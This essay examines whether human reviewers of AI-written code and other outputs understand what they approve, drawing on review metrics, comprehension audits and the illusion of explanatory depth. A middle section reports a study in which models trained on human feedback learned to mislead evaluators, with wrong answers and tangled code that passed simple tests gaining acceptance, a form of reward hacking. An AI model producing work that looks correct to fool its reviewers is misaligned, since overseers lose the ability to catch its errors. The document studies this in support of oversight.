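# Testing whether human reviewers understand AI outputs or only approve them

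## Approval and understanding in AI-assisted review

In assisted review, a person judges an AI system's output with help from an AI assistant that summarises the output, explains it, criticises it or recommends a verdict. The output may be software, a summary of a medical record or a draft policy, and the assistant may be the same model that produced it. If the reviewer accepts the output, the approval is recorded in the same form regardless of what the reviewer knew. Organisations can count approvals easily, and a good assistant lets each reviewer give more of them in a day, but it is much harder to determine whether reviewers understand what they approve.

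In an ordinary software case, two people have changed the same file at the same time, and an AI system has to combine their conflicting versions, a task known as resolving a merge conflict. The system writes a one-line summary saying that it kept the newer version. The automated tests pass. An engineer reads the summary and approves the change, which goes into the product and works.

The engineer was right to approve the merge, but may have done so through luck, trust or understanding. With perhaps forty changes in the queue, the engineer may have approved this one without checking it, and it happened to be sound. The engineer may instead have known that the assistant is seldom wrong about merges and relied on that. Or the engineer may have opened the file, seen that the older version still called a web address that the team had removed, and concluded that only the newer version could work.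 In all three cases, the log shows only a name, a time and the word "approved".

Reviewers who understand a change and reviewers who only approve it give different answers only when the facts change. If the older version had been the right one and the summary had been worded just as confidently, only the engineer who had looked would have rejected the change. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), the source of the merge summary example, defines a rubber stamp as approval "invariant to content", meaning the reviewer would have approved whatever the content was.

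The share of approvals that turn out well also does not show whether a reviewer understands the changes. Suppose that 5 changes in every 100 are faulty. An engineer who approves everything unread will be right 95 times and catch none of the faults. A colleague who rejects 4 of the 5 faulty changes and approves all the sound ones will be right 99 times, a difference of only four percentage points.

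Trusting a good assistant is often reasonable, especially for a minor change. But a reviewer who only trusts the assistant adds no second check and repeats its mistakes, an error researchers call overreliance. An assistant built on the same model that wrote the code may well have the same blind spots.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

According to the philosopher James Woodward, a good explanation lets a person answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which means working out how the result would have changed under other conditions. Petri Ylikoski, writing on the illusion of depth of understanding in science, treats understanding as an ability of this kind and separates it from the feeling of having understood, which a person can have without the ability.

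On this view, a reviewer understands an output to the extent that they can say what it does and why, what would change it, and where it may fail. The evidence is how well they answer such questions, since reviewers who say they understand may only feel that they do. For the merged file, a reviewer might be asked what would happen if another program still used the removed address, or which version the system should have kept if the team had decided to restore it. An engineer may answer some of these questions and miss others. For example, someone who can describe a function line by line may not be able to predict what it will do with an empty input.

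Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose oral examinations of the people responsible for AI-assisted research. Under their marking scheme, to pass on software, the team must explain why the code works and how it should behave, including in unusual cases and when it fails. The team must also be able to compare the specification with the delivered code, name the assumptions and dependencies, and defend the choice of tests. A team that draws a poor conclusion from an experiment can still pass, because the scheme treats errors of scientific judgment separately. That seems right, since people can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still be mistaken about what to do with it.

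### The output, the system and the subject matter

A claim that reviewers "understand the AI" may refer to the specific output, the system that produced it, or the subject matter. Understanding the output means understanding the merged file and the reason for keeping one version. Understanding the system includes knowing its habits, such as a tendency to prefer recent edits whatever they contain. The subject matter here is the product, its network addresses and the other programs that depend on them.

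A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who has worked on the product for years but has not opened the file knows the subject matter and nothing about the output. A newcomer who has used the same AI system elsewhere for a year may predict its behavior well but have no way to tell whether the old address is in use.

The marking scheme of Bodkin and colleagues relies on the same separation. Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process that led to them, and must know the findings well. They need to know much less about the internals of AI models. They need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field can explain, since the field understands those causes poorly and nobody could pass otherwise. So a reviewer can understand an output well enough to take responsibility for it while knowing little about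 how the model produced it.

Lumbroso describes a more extreme division in his own work. He had AI systems build a mobile application whose purpose he knew completely but whose programming language he could not judge. He could check on the screen whether each planned task worked. The reasons he received for technical choices were, in his terms, legible to him (he could read them) and contestable (he could see what would overturn them), but only someone else could verify them against the code. One practitioner's account proves little about other reviewers, but it does show how a person may oversee an output competently at one level and have to take the next level on trust.

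The understanding may also be spread across several people. Bodkin and colleagues require only that, for each important aspect of the work, some responsible person can answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise describes arrangements in which a domain expert reviews borderline cases while developers monitor the system's behaviour over time. A low score for one reviewer therefore does not prove that the team lacks the knowledge, but it still matters if that reviewer is the only person who looks at the output before release.

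### How much understanding is enough

The most developed attempt to define a minimum comes from Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the lowest level of understanding at which a person, in a given field and role and with AI help, can still exercise meaningful oversight. Below the threshold the person may go on approving outputs, but without the footing to judge them. Three capacities make it up, and strength in one does not compensate for the loss of another:

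- *Verification* is the capacity to try to prove an output wrong, by finding steps without support or contradictions that fluent wording hides. The engineer with the merged file would search the rest of the code for remaining uses of the old address.
- *Reconstruction* is the capacity to rebuild the reasoning behind an output, with its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an automated summary. It matters most when the service fails at night and someone has to work out which assumption was false.
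- *Boundary awareness* is the capacity to recognise that a task should stop or go to someone else, because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. The engineer might notice that the change touches payment code that nobody on the team knows.

Reviewers can meet this standard without being able to do the whole job by hand. Lin and colleagues ask developers to reason about how the code can fail, what its design is for and which invariants it must preserve, but not to remember a programming language's syntax. An invariant is a condition that always has to hold, such as an account balance matching the list of transactions.

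They also distinguish the threshold from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. A reviewer may defer when busy and still be able to reconstruct the reasoning when something goes wrong. Another may question every recommendation this month while gradually losing that ability through long reliance on finished answers. Test designers therefore cannot assume that reviewers who question recommendations at work would do well on an examination, or that those who do well on an examination will question recommendations at work.

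For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest four checks, all done without AI: walking through the invariants of a piece of code, diagnosing a deliberately inserted bug, giving the rationale for an extension before writing it, and tracing the causes of a past incident. In the failure they describe, engineers stop debugging and hand each problem back to the AI, while hidden faults accumulate.

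*Position* is a position paper and gives no measured threshold, so an organisation that adopts the idea still has to choose its own tasks and pass mark. The paper also relies on argument for its claim that oversight tends to collapse at a certain point rather than weaken gradually. It argues that the assistant covers for the reviewer's gaps while work is routine, so nothing seems wrong until an unusual fault requires real understanding. This is plausible, but a gradual loss would look just as sudden from outside if serious faults were rare. Only repeated testing of the same people could distinguish the two. The case for testing holds either way, because ordinary results give little warning.

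### Oversight that needs only a decision

Much of what is called human oversight requires none of these capacities. In October 2026, Lumbroso distinguished two uses of language in delegated work. Language is "cybernetic" when it coordinates action, as an instruction or a recommendation does, and "epistemic" when it coordinates understanding, so that the hearer can check whether the words fit the facts. A checkpoint where a reviewer only has to accept or reject an output is cybernetic, and a reviewer who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. Lumbroso does not object to one-word approvals, which may follow careful thought, provided that the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

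Lumbroso's example of the weaker kind comes from Virginia's courts. Judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies saw a ticked box, based on a risk score, that recommended an alternative to prison. They complied with the state's guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or imposed an ordinary sentence within the guideline range, and neither choice required a written reason. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, which Lumbroso discusses, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The state's annual count of compliance could not reveal this pattern. The study could detect it only in the aggregate and could not show the grounds for any single sentence. Lumbroso points out that the study also does not establish that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since people can write reasons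 to fit a decision they have already made.

His remedy is to record with every consequential choice the condition that would have reversed it, in a form an outsider can test. This is close to Woodward's question, applied to a decision. For the merge, the condition might be that the old address was still in service, in which case the older version would have won. In Lumbroso's own test, a second reader uses the written record to predict how the AI system would choose if the task changed, and a fresh run of the system shows whether the prediction holds. This gives some information about the record and the system but little about the reviewer, who can sign an excellent record without reading it. Finding out what the reviewer understands requires asking the reviewer what would have changed the choice.

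Effective oversight requires control as well as understanding. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person who intervenes must be able to recognise that action is necessary and to carry it out. Poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. A reviewer who passes every comprehension test may still lack the power to stop a release.

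### Why the question has become pressing

AI now writes most new code at leading AI companies, though their figures do not all measure the same thing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of production code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

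Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75 per cent of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). He described this code as approved by engineers, which does not establish what the engineers understood.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that AI was writing roughly 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which relied on another outlet's account. The company's own *Research acceleration* (2026) gives no share of code, but reports that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. More than half of the successful tasks that would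 take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. An intervention shows that someone was paying attention but, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, not whether they had understood the code or had merely seen that the result was wrong.

As AI writes more of the code, people spend more of their time reviewing it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company. Companies outside the AI industry have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, review times rose and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so the gains in coding productivity did not fully translate into output.

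Human review limits how fast AI development can go, and many people want it to. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said in a 2024 statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work is meaningless unless the approver understands it. That goes a little too far, since an approver who relies on good tests without understanding the work still has the authority to stop it and can still answer for the decision. But that approver cannot catch errors the tests miss, and catching them is a large part of the reason for human review.

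A company can relieve the review bottleneck by helping reviewers understand faster or by letting them approve with less understanding. Both appear in the records as more approvals per day. Automated review can do some of the work. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. Some engineers already plan for people to set the direction and look only at exceptions, which would require far less human understanding. There are signs that people are starting to understand less of the work. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, and a company would have to measure how common such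 days are.

The available measures differ in what the reviewer has to do and in which kind of understanding they test. Self-ratings are subject to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Results from prediction, explanation, planted errors and confidence scoring all depend on whether the reviewer may use the assistant during the test. If so, the score reflects the two together, so measuring the reviewer's own understanding requires an unaided test.

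| Measure | What the reviewer does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activity records | Works as usual while software logs approvals, minutes and comments | The amount of review activity, with no direct evidence of understanding |
| Self-rating | Rates his or her own understanding on a scale | How well the reviewer believes he or she understands |
| Prediction | Says what the system will produce for a new or altered input | Understanding of the system |
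| Explanation and questions | Explains an output, then answers questions about causes, changes and failures | Understanding of this output and of the subject matter behind it |
| Planted errors | Reviews material that contains known faults | The ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones |
| Confidence scoring | States how sure he or she is of each judgment | Whether the reviewer knows where his or her understanding runs out |

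## What approval counts, review times and comment rates can show

Activity records are the easiest evidence to collect about a review, because the software used for the work already produces them. An organisation can use them to measure how many of the items they see each reviewer approves, both as a count and as a share, as well as how long reviewers take, how much they write and how often they intervene. These figures cannot establish that a reviewer understood an item, since the reviewer never has to answer a question about it, but some can rule it out. Someone who spent two seconds on a ten-page document did not read it. An hour is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have studied the document or left it open while doing something else.

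### Items approved

A count of approvals can rule out understanding only when reviewers could not have examined that many cases in the time they worked. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described such a case at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on the company's list of accepted procedures for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

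Even without the timings, the number of denials would have shown that one medical director could not have weighed each patient's medical history. The director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those two months contain about 40 working days, so a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings. Two members later sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, as The Hospitalist reported. The speed of the denials means that the doctors' signatures added almost no medical judgment to the algorithm's result, though it does not prove the denials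 were wrong, since the list may have been right about most claims. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, a number that rises when doctors spend less time reading each case.

Few approval counts are high enough to show by themselves that a reviewer couldn't have understood the changes. An engineer who approves 40 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 12 minutes for each, which may be plenty or far too little, depending on the changes. A count in that range has to be read together with other figures, such as review times and comment rates.

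### The approval rate

The approval rate is the share of items that a reviewer accepts. Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a person's computer, generate a lot of data on approval rates because many of them ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

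A high approval rate alone does not show that Claude Code users approve requests without checking them. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97. The rate also leaves out requests that users have arranged not to see. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. This could mean that they read plans more closely than commands, but people also turn down a sound plan because they would prefer a different one.

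Checking whether approvals were careful requires knowing which requests should have been refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. That decline would barely change the overall approval rate, because dangerous requests are such a small part of the total.

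Anthropic published the experiment to argue for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose own work was at risk. Even so, people who read each request would be unlikely to miss so many.

Part of the problem is that approval requests show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the whole request and still not know what it permits. Repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating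 it as a sign of growing trust. Anthropic described the problem as approval fatigue in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, in which 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An organisation therefore cannot assume that people who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reports, but few people have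 a motive to exaggerate this habit.

A very high approval rate can result from either careful or careless review. A lower rate does not settle the question either, because two reviewers can reject the same share of items while one of them rejects the wrong ones. The rate shows only that a reviewer who approved everything stopped none of the faults.

### Time per item

Review time is more useful, but only if the length of the item is known. In June 2026, the average AI-assisted change that people reviewed in a large set of open-source AI projects (described below) was about 770 lines long. A reviewer who approved a change of that length in 30 seconds would have had to read more than 25 lines a second to read all of it.

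The recorded review time may leave out work the reviewer did elsewhere, such as discussing the design with the colleague responsible for the change or reading the code earlier in another program. Many of the changed lines may also be in tool-generated files that nobody needs to read. A fair test compares all the time the reviewer spent on the change with the minimum time needed to read the lines that a person should read. If the time spent is still far below that minimum, the reviewer can't have understood the change as a whole, though they may have understood the one part they looked at.

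Long reviews are harder to interpret, and the best evidence on them comes from an experiment that is now two years old. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours outputs with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes outputs better or only more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, using rewards from models that had learned from human judgments. They trained another to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

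The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Reviewers also accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
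| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases given in the paper's abstract as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers accepted wrong outputs about 60 per cent more often in both cases.

The student programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program written after the model's training, compared with 540 on those written before it, and wrote slightly more tests. Judged by time alone, they would have seemed a little more diligent, but their share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The faulty programs had become harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests, which those programs tended to pass. On the question task, the timings showed no difference because readers used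 the full three minutes in both conditions. A passage of that length takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they could search it for the relevant lines but could not read it through.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. The programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant. The models had seven billion parameters and are long out of date, so the experiment cannot show how often a current system would mislead a reviewer. It does show that reviewers can spend as much time and test as much as before and still do worse because the material has changed.

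The number of review rounds is also ambiguous. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, worse code or reviewers' difficulty in working out what a change was for.

### Review rates and comments per thousand lines

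Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the oral examinations described in the previous section, also measured whether human review has kept up with AI-assisted coding. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other people can read, comment on and approve before someone merges them. Their data came from the public records of 224 organisations on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, and covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

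Where the team found no trace of AI use, the share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by at least one person other than the author stayed near 80 per cent. Such a figure, which an organisation might well present as proof of oversight, can show that most changes received some human review. It can't show how careful that review was, because a one-word approval counts the same as a day's reading.

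The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than for others. This gap appears when the team pools all pull requests, which gives the most weight to the busiest projects. When they weight each project by its number of regular contributors, both groups have a review rate of about 78 per cent in June 2026. The gap therefore seems to come from a limited number of projects that merge a great many AI-assisted changes per contributor, and it is weak evidence that reviewers in general give AI-written code less scrutiny.

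Another 42 accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which is usually a sign of automation. Their review rate fell from roughly half in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026. But among projects that were active throughout, it was still 44 per cent, so much of the fall reflects new projects entering the data.

Human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of that level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46 per cent for the others. Bodkin and colleagues think the drop suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

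The number of comments per line can fall because reviewers write fewer comments or because changes get longer. Dividing the team's line totals by the number of reviewed pull requests separates the two effects. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed pull request fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups. Reviewers were writing about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the rest of the decline came from longer changes. The totals include machine-generated files, and automated reviewers may now raise small points that people used to raise. Reviewers' attention to each line has probably fallen, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

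The comparison between the two groups is also weak because the team could identify AI use only from traces such as a credit line that some tools add to their work. About 17 per cent of pull requests carried one by spring 2026, but the true share of AI use must be higher, so the group without detected AI use contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. Open-source projects also differ from the private code of AI companies, where the concern is greatest. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures are no evidence of good comprehension and that changes do not prove bad comprehension. They would use the figures to decide which work an auditor should examine.

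The content of review comments matters more than their amount, and it is hard to classify at scale. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. That figure does not by itself show that people approve AI-written code without checking it. In projects where the team could compare agents' pull requests with human ones, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the human ones. Most of the unreviewed work came from other projects. A maintainer may also have read a change and merged it without commenting, which the team had to count as no review.

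The team first tried to separate substantive criticism from routine remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), but merged the two categories because the people labelling the comments disagreed so often. Any comment count from an organisation's own logs will contain the same mixture. A single comment can still be good evidence. For example, a reviewer who correctly writes that a function will fail on an empty list has shown some understanding of that function. The absence of such comments is much weaker evidence, because people who understand a sound change often have nothing to add.

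### The rate of human intervention

AI companies increasingly report how often people step in while an AI system works. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This shows that people were involved in most of the changes but, like OpenAI's figures on intervention, it doesn't show what those people understood.

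A person can steer an agent with little knowledge of the code. Duma and colleagues found that instructions to an AI tool made up 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests, against under 2 per cent on pull requests written by humans. A typical instruction tells the tool to fix a failed formatting check. A person can write this without knowing why the check failed, because the screen shows the failure in red.

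Some interventions require more understanding than others. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had intervened, 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 54 per cent that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 per cent that it had changed more than they had asked. An intervention rate combines cases where a reviewer only had to glance at the list of changed files to see that there were too many with cases where the reviewer needed some idea of a simpler approach to recognise an overcomplicated one.

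A change in the intervention rate is also ambiguous. Supervisors may intervene less often because the agent has improved or because they have stopped looking, and they may intervene more often only because the agent is making more obvious mistakes. Recording the reason for each intervention would help, because someone else could then check whether the reason was right.

### How review becomes nominal under overload

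Even when reviewers are diligent, approval counts, review times and comment rates can fail to reflect how well they understand what they review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares the reviewing time needed with the time available. If *V* items arrive in a period, each takes time *L* to review properly, and *C* is the reviewing time available, reviewers can review everything properly only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Above that limit, they must skip some items or spend less time on each, and either way they detect a smaller share of the errors.

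Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week for review and each change needs nine minutes, which is enough time for 200 changes. If 5% of the changes are faulty and the engineer catches 80% of those, that means catching 8 faulty changes a week and missing 2. An AI system then doubles the output to 400 changes, 20 of them faulty. The engineer now has half as long for each change and catches only 40% of the faulty ones, which is still 8 a week, but misses 12.

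Weekly approvals have risen from 192 to 392, and the approval rate has moved only from 96 to 98 per cent. The engineer has rejected as many faulty changes as before, so review looks as useful in the records as it did, although six times as many faults reach the product. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and undetected errors can increase without affecting the number they observe. The only warning in the log is the fall in time per item. The number of changes the engineer understood per hour would be a better warning, but measuring it would require testing the engineer.

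Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers check less and approve more when they have less time. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted, and research that Naito cites found that they then search less, grant more patents and grant patents of lower average validity. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand, though the survey cannot show which caused the other.

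Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by about 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted his theoretical model to data from any institution. He also limits it to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone may submit work and no mechanical test can settle whether it is correct. Software companies differ in both respects. Automated tests can check part of the code, and the company controls how much its own AI systems produce, so it can reduce the volume if its reviewers can't keep up.

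## Asking reviewers how well they understand

Activity records don't measure what reviewers know, so an organisation may decide to ask them. A question such as "How well do you understand this change, from 1 to 7?" takes a few seconds to answer and suits almost any kind of output. But people tend to answer from a feeling of having understood, which is unreliable. Ylikoski (2009) explains in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that people use this feeling to decide when they know enough to stop looking. A reviewer who gets the feeling too soon will stop reading too soon and then rate their understanding highly, so some of the worst reviews will come with high ratings.

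### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a way to expose this error, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. As Ylikoski and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
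2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rate their knowledge again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires an understanding of the mechanism, and give another rating. For a lock, such a question might be how to pick it.
5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rate once more what they had known at the start.

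In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson reports that the training example is a crossbow. Wilson's own experiments follow the same pattern. The written explanation has to show "precisely how each step causes the next step". The original instructions, reproduced in the online summary *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*, also ask people to write "GAP" wherever they are unsure how two steps connect.

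Ratings dropped as people went through these steps, and many were surprised by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve studies. The first six established the illusion, mostly with mechanical devices, and the next four compared different kinds of knowledge. The illusion also appeared for natural phenomena such as earthquakes. It was much weaker or absent for facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and narratives (the plots of films), where people rated their knowledge fairly accurately. In the last two studies, Rozenblit and Keil looked for the source of the misplaced confidence and found that the illusion was strongest for things with visible working parts, which let people piece together an explanation while looking at them.

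Rozenblit and Keil concluded from this contrast that they had found more than ordinary overconfidence. The contrast also suggests that some of a reviewer's self-ratings are more reliable than others. An engineer who claims to know a fact, such as which files a change touches, is probably right, but people tend to be wrong when they claim to know why a change works.

Later researchers have found the illusion in children, lay adults and experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They had expected power to make the illusion worse, but feeling powerful had only a small effect on it, although it did make people more overconfident in general. There is therefore little reason to think that senior reviewers are much more prone to the illusion than junior ones.

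### Why people overrate what they can explain

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, and all of them are present in assisted review. People confuse what they remember with what they can work out while looking at the object. With the code and the assistant's summary on the screen, a reviewer can answer many questions by looking, and may not notice how few they could answer with the window closed. People also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel familiar with the brake lines and pads too, and an engineer who knows what a function is for may feel the same about the code inside it.

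The other two causes concern the lack of feedback. A person trying to name the capital of Peru knows at once whether an answer has come to mind, but it is less obvious when an explanation is complete, so people find it hard to test themselves on one. People also seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from. Approving a change doesn't correct this, because the reviewer doesn't have to explain anything.

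A more recent proposal is that people do not separate their own knowledge from knowledge they could get from others. In experiments that Wilson describes, people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if they learned that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to look up. A reviewer with an assistant is always in that position. Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributes, but this one suggests that reviewers may rate their understanding higher simply because the assistant is available.

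### What a fall in the ratings means

When people rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain how it works, the obvious interpretation is that the attempt exposed gaps in their knowledge of zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation in three preregistered experiments by having people re-rate their understanding of things they had not explained.

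In the first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device and also for the other five. The second experiment, with 327 people, added a comparison group who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as in the group that explained a device. Part of the usual drop is therefore not caused by explaining and may come from answering the same question twice.

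The third experiment, with 264 people, mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions such as the effect of trade with China. As before, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. People who explained how a speedometer works rated their knowledge of speedometers higher than before, but lowered their ratings for everything else. The same happened when people explained how snow forms. It is hard to see how a gap in someone's knowledge of speedometers could cause this.

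Meyers and colleagues suggest either that a feeling of ignorance about one topic spreads to others or that the illusion is a form of general overconfidence after all, but they cannot tell from their data which is right. The experiments also have weaknesses. More people appear to have dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation. Participants also gave all their second ratings on one page, which, as Wilson points out, may have encouraged them to compare the items and adjust their ratings together.

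Wilson avoided that problem by asking for the second ratings one at a time, and still found the spread. The 69 students in the analysis rated twelve household devices and explained six of them. Their average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The averages imply a fall of about half a point for the explained devices and nine tenths of a point for the others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because students re-rated the unexplained devices last, when six attempts at explaining might have discouraged them, and no group re-rated the devices without explaining any.

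Wilson also found the best evidence that ratings fall partly because of what people discover about the item they explain. Research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, and students estimated what share of the possible information they had given. Students who gave less detailed explanations lowered their ratings more. A student whose estimate was ten percentage points lower reduced the rating by about a third of a point more. The quality of the explanations had no detectable effect on the ratings of unexplained devices. So a lower rating after an explanation probably reflects both a real discovery about that item and a general loss of confidence, but we cannot tell from one person's rating how much each contributed.

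People may also be answering a different question the second time. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, object that the initial rating does not specify which kind of understanding people should judge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker, who may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. It reports that people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings still fell in Meyers and colleagues' second experiment, where people were told at the outset to judge themselves by their ability to explain the causal chain.

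Regression to the mean is another possible cause. A rating that is unusually high partly by chance will probably be closer to the average the second time. Wilson lists this as a rival account of the illusion and notes that nobody had tested it directly. Regression can't easily explain a fall in the average rating, because it should raise the accidentally low ratings as much as it lowers the high ones. But it is a serious problem when someone selects cases by their scores. For example, an organisation that re-examines only its most confident reviewers will see their ratings fall even if the examination taught them nothing.

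Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) discuss the same statistical effect in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, as part of a debate about whether scientists suffer from such illusions. They relate it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it. The illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to the Dunning-Kruger effect, but so may chance. A group chosen for its low test scores will include some people who were unlucky on the day, and their self-ratings will look inflated next to those scores.

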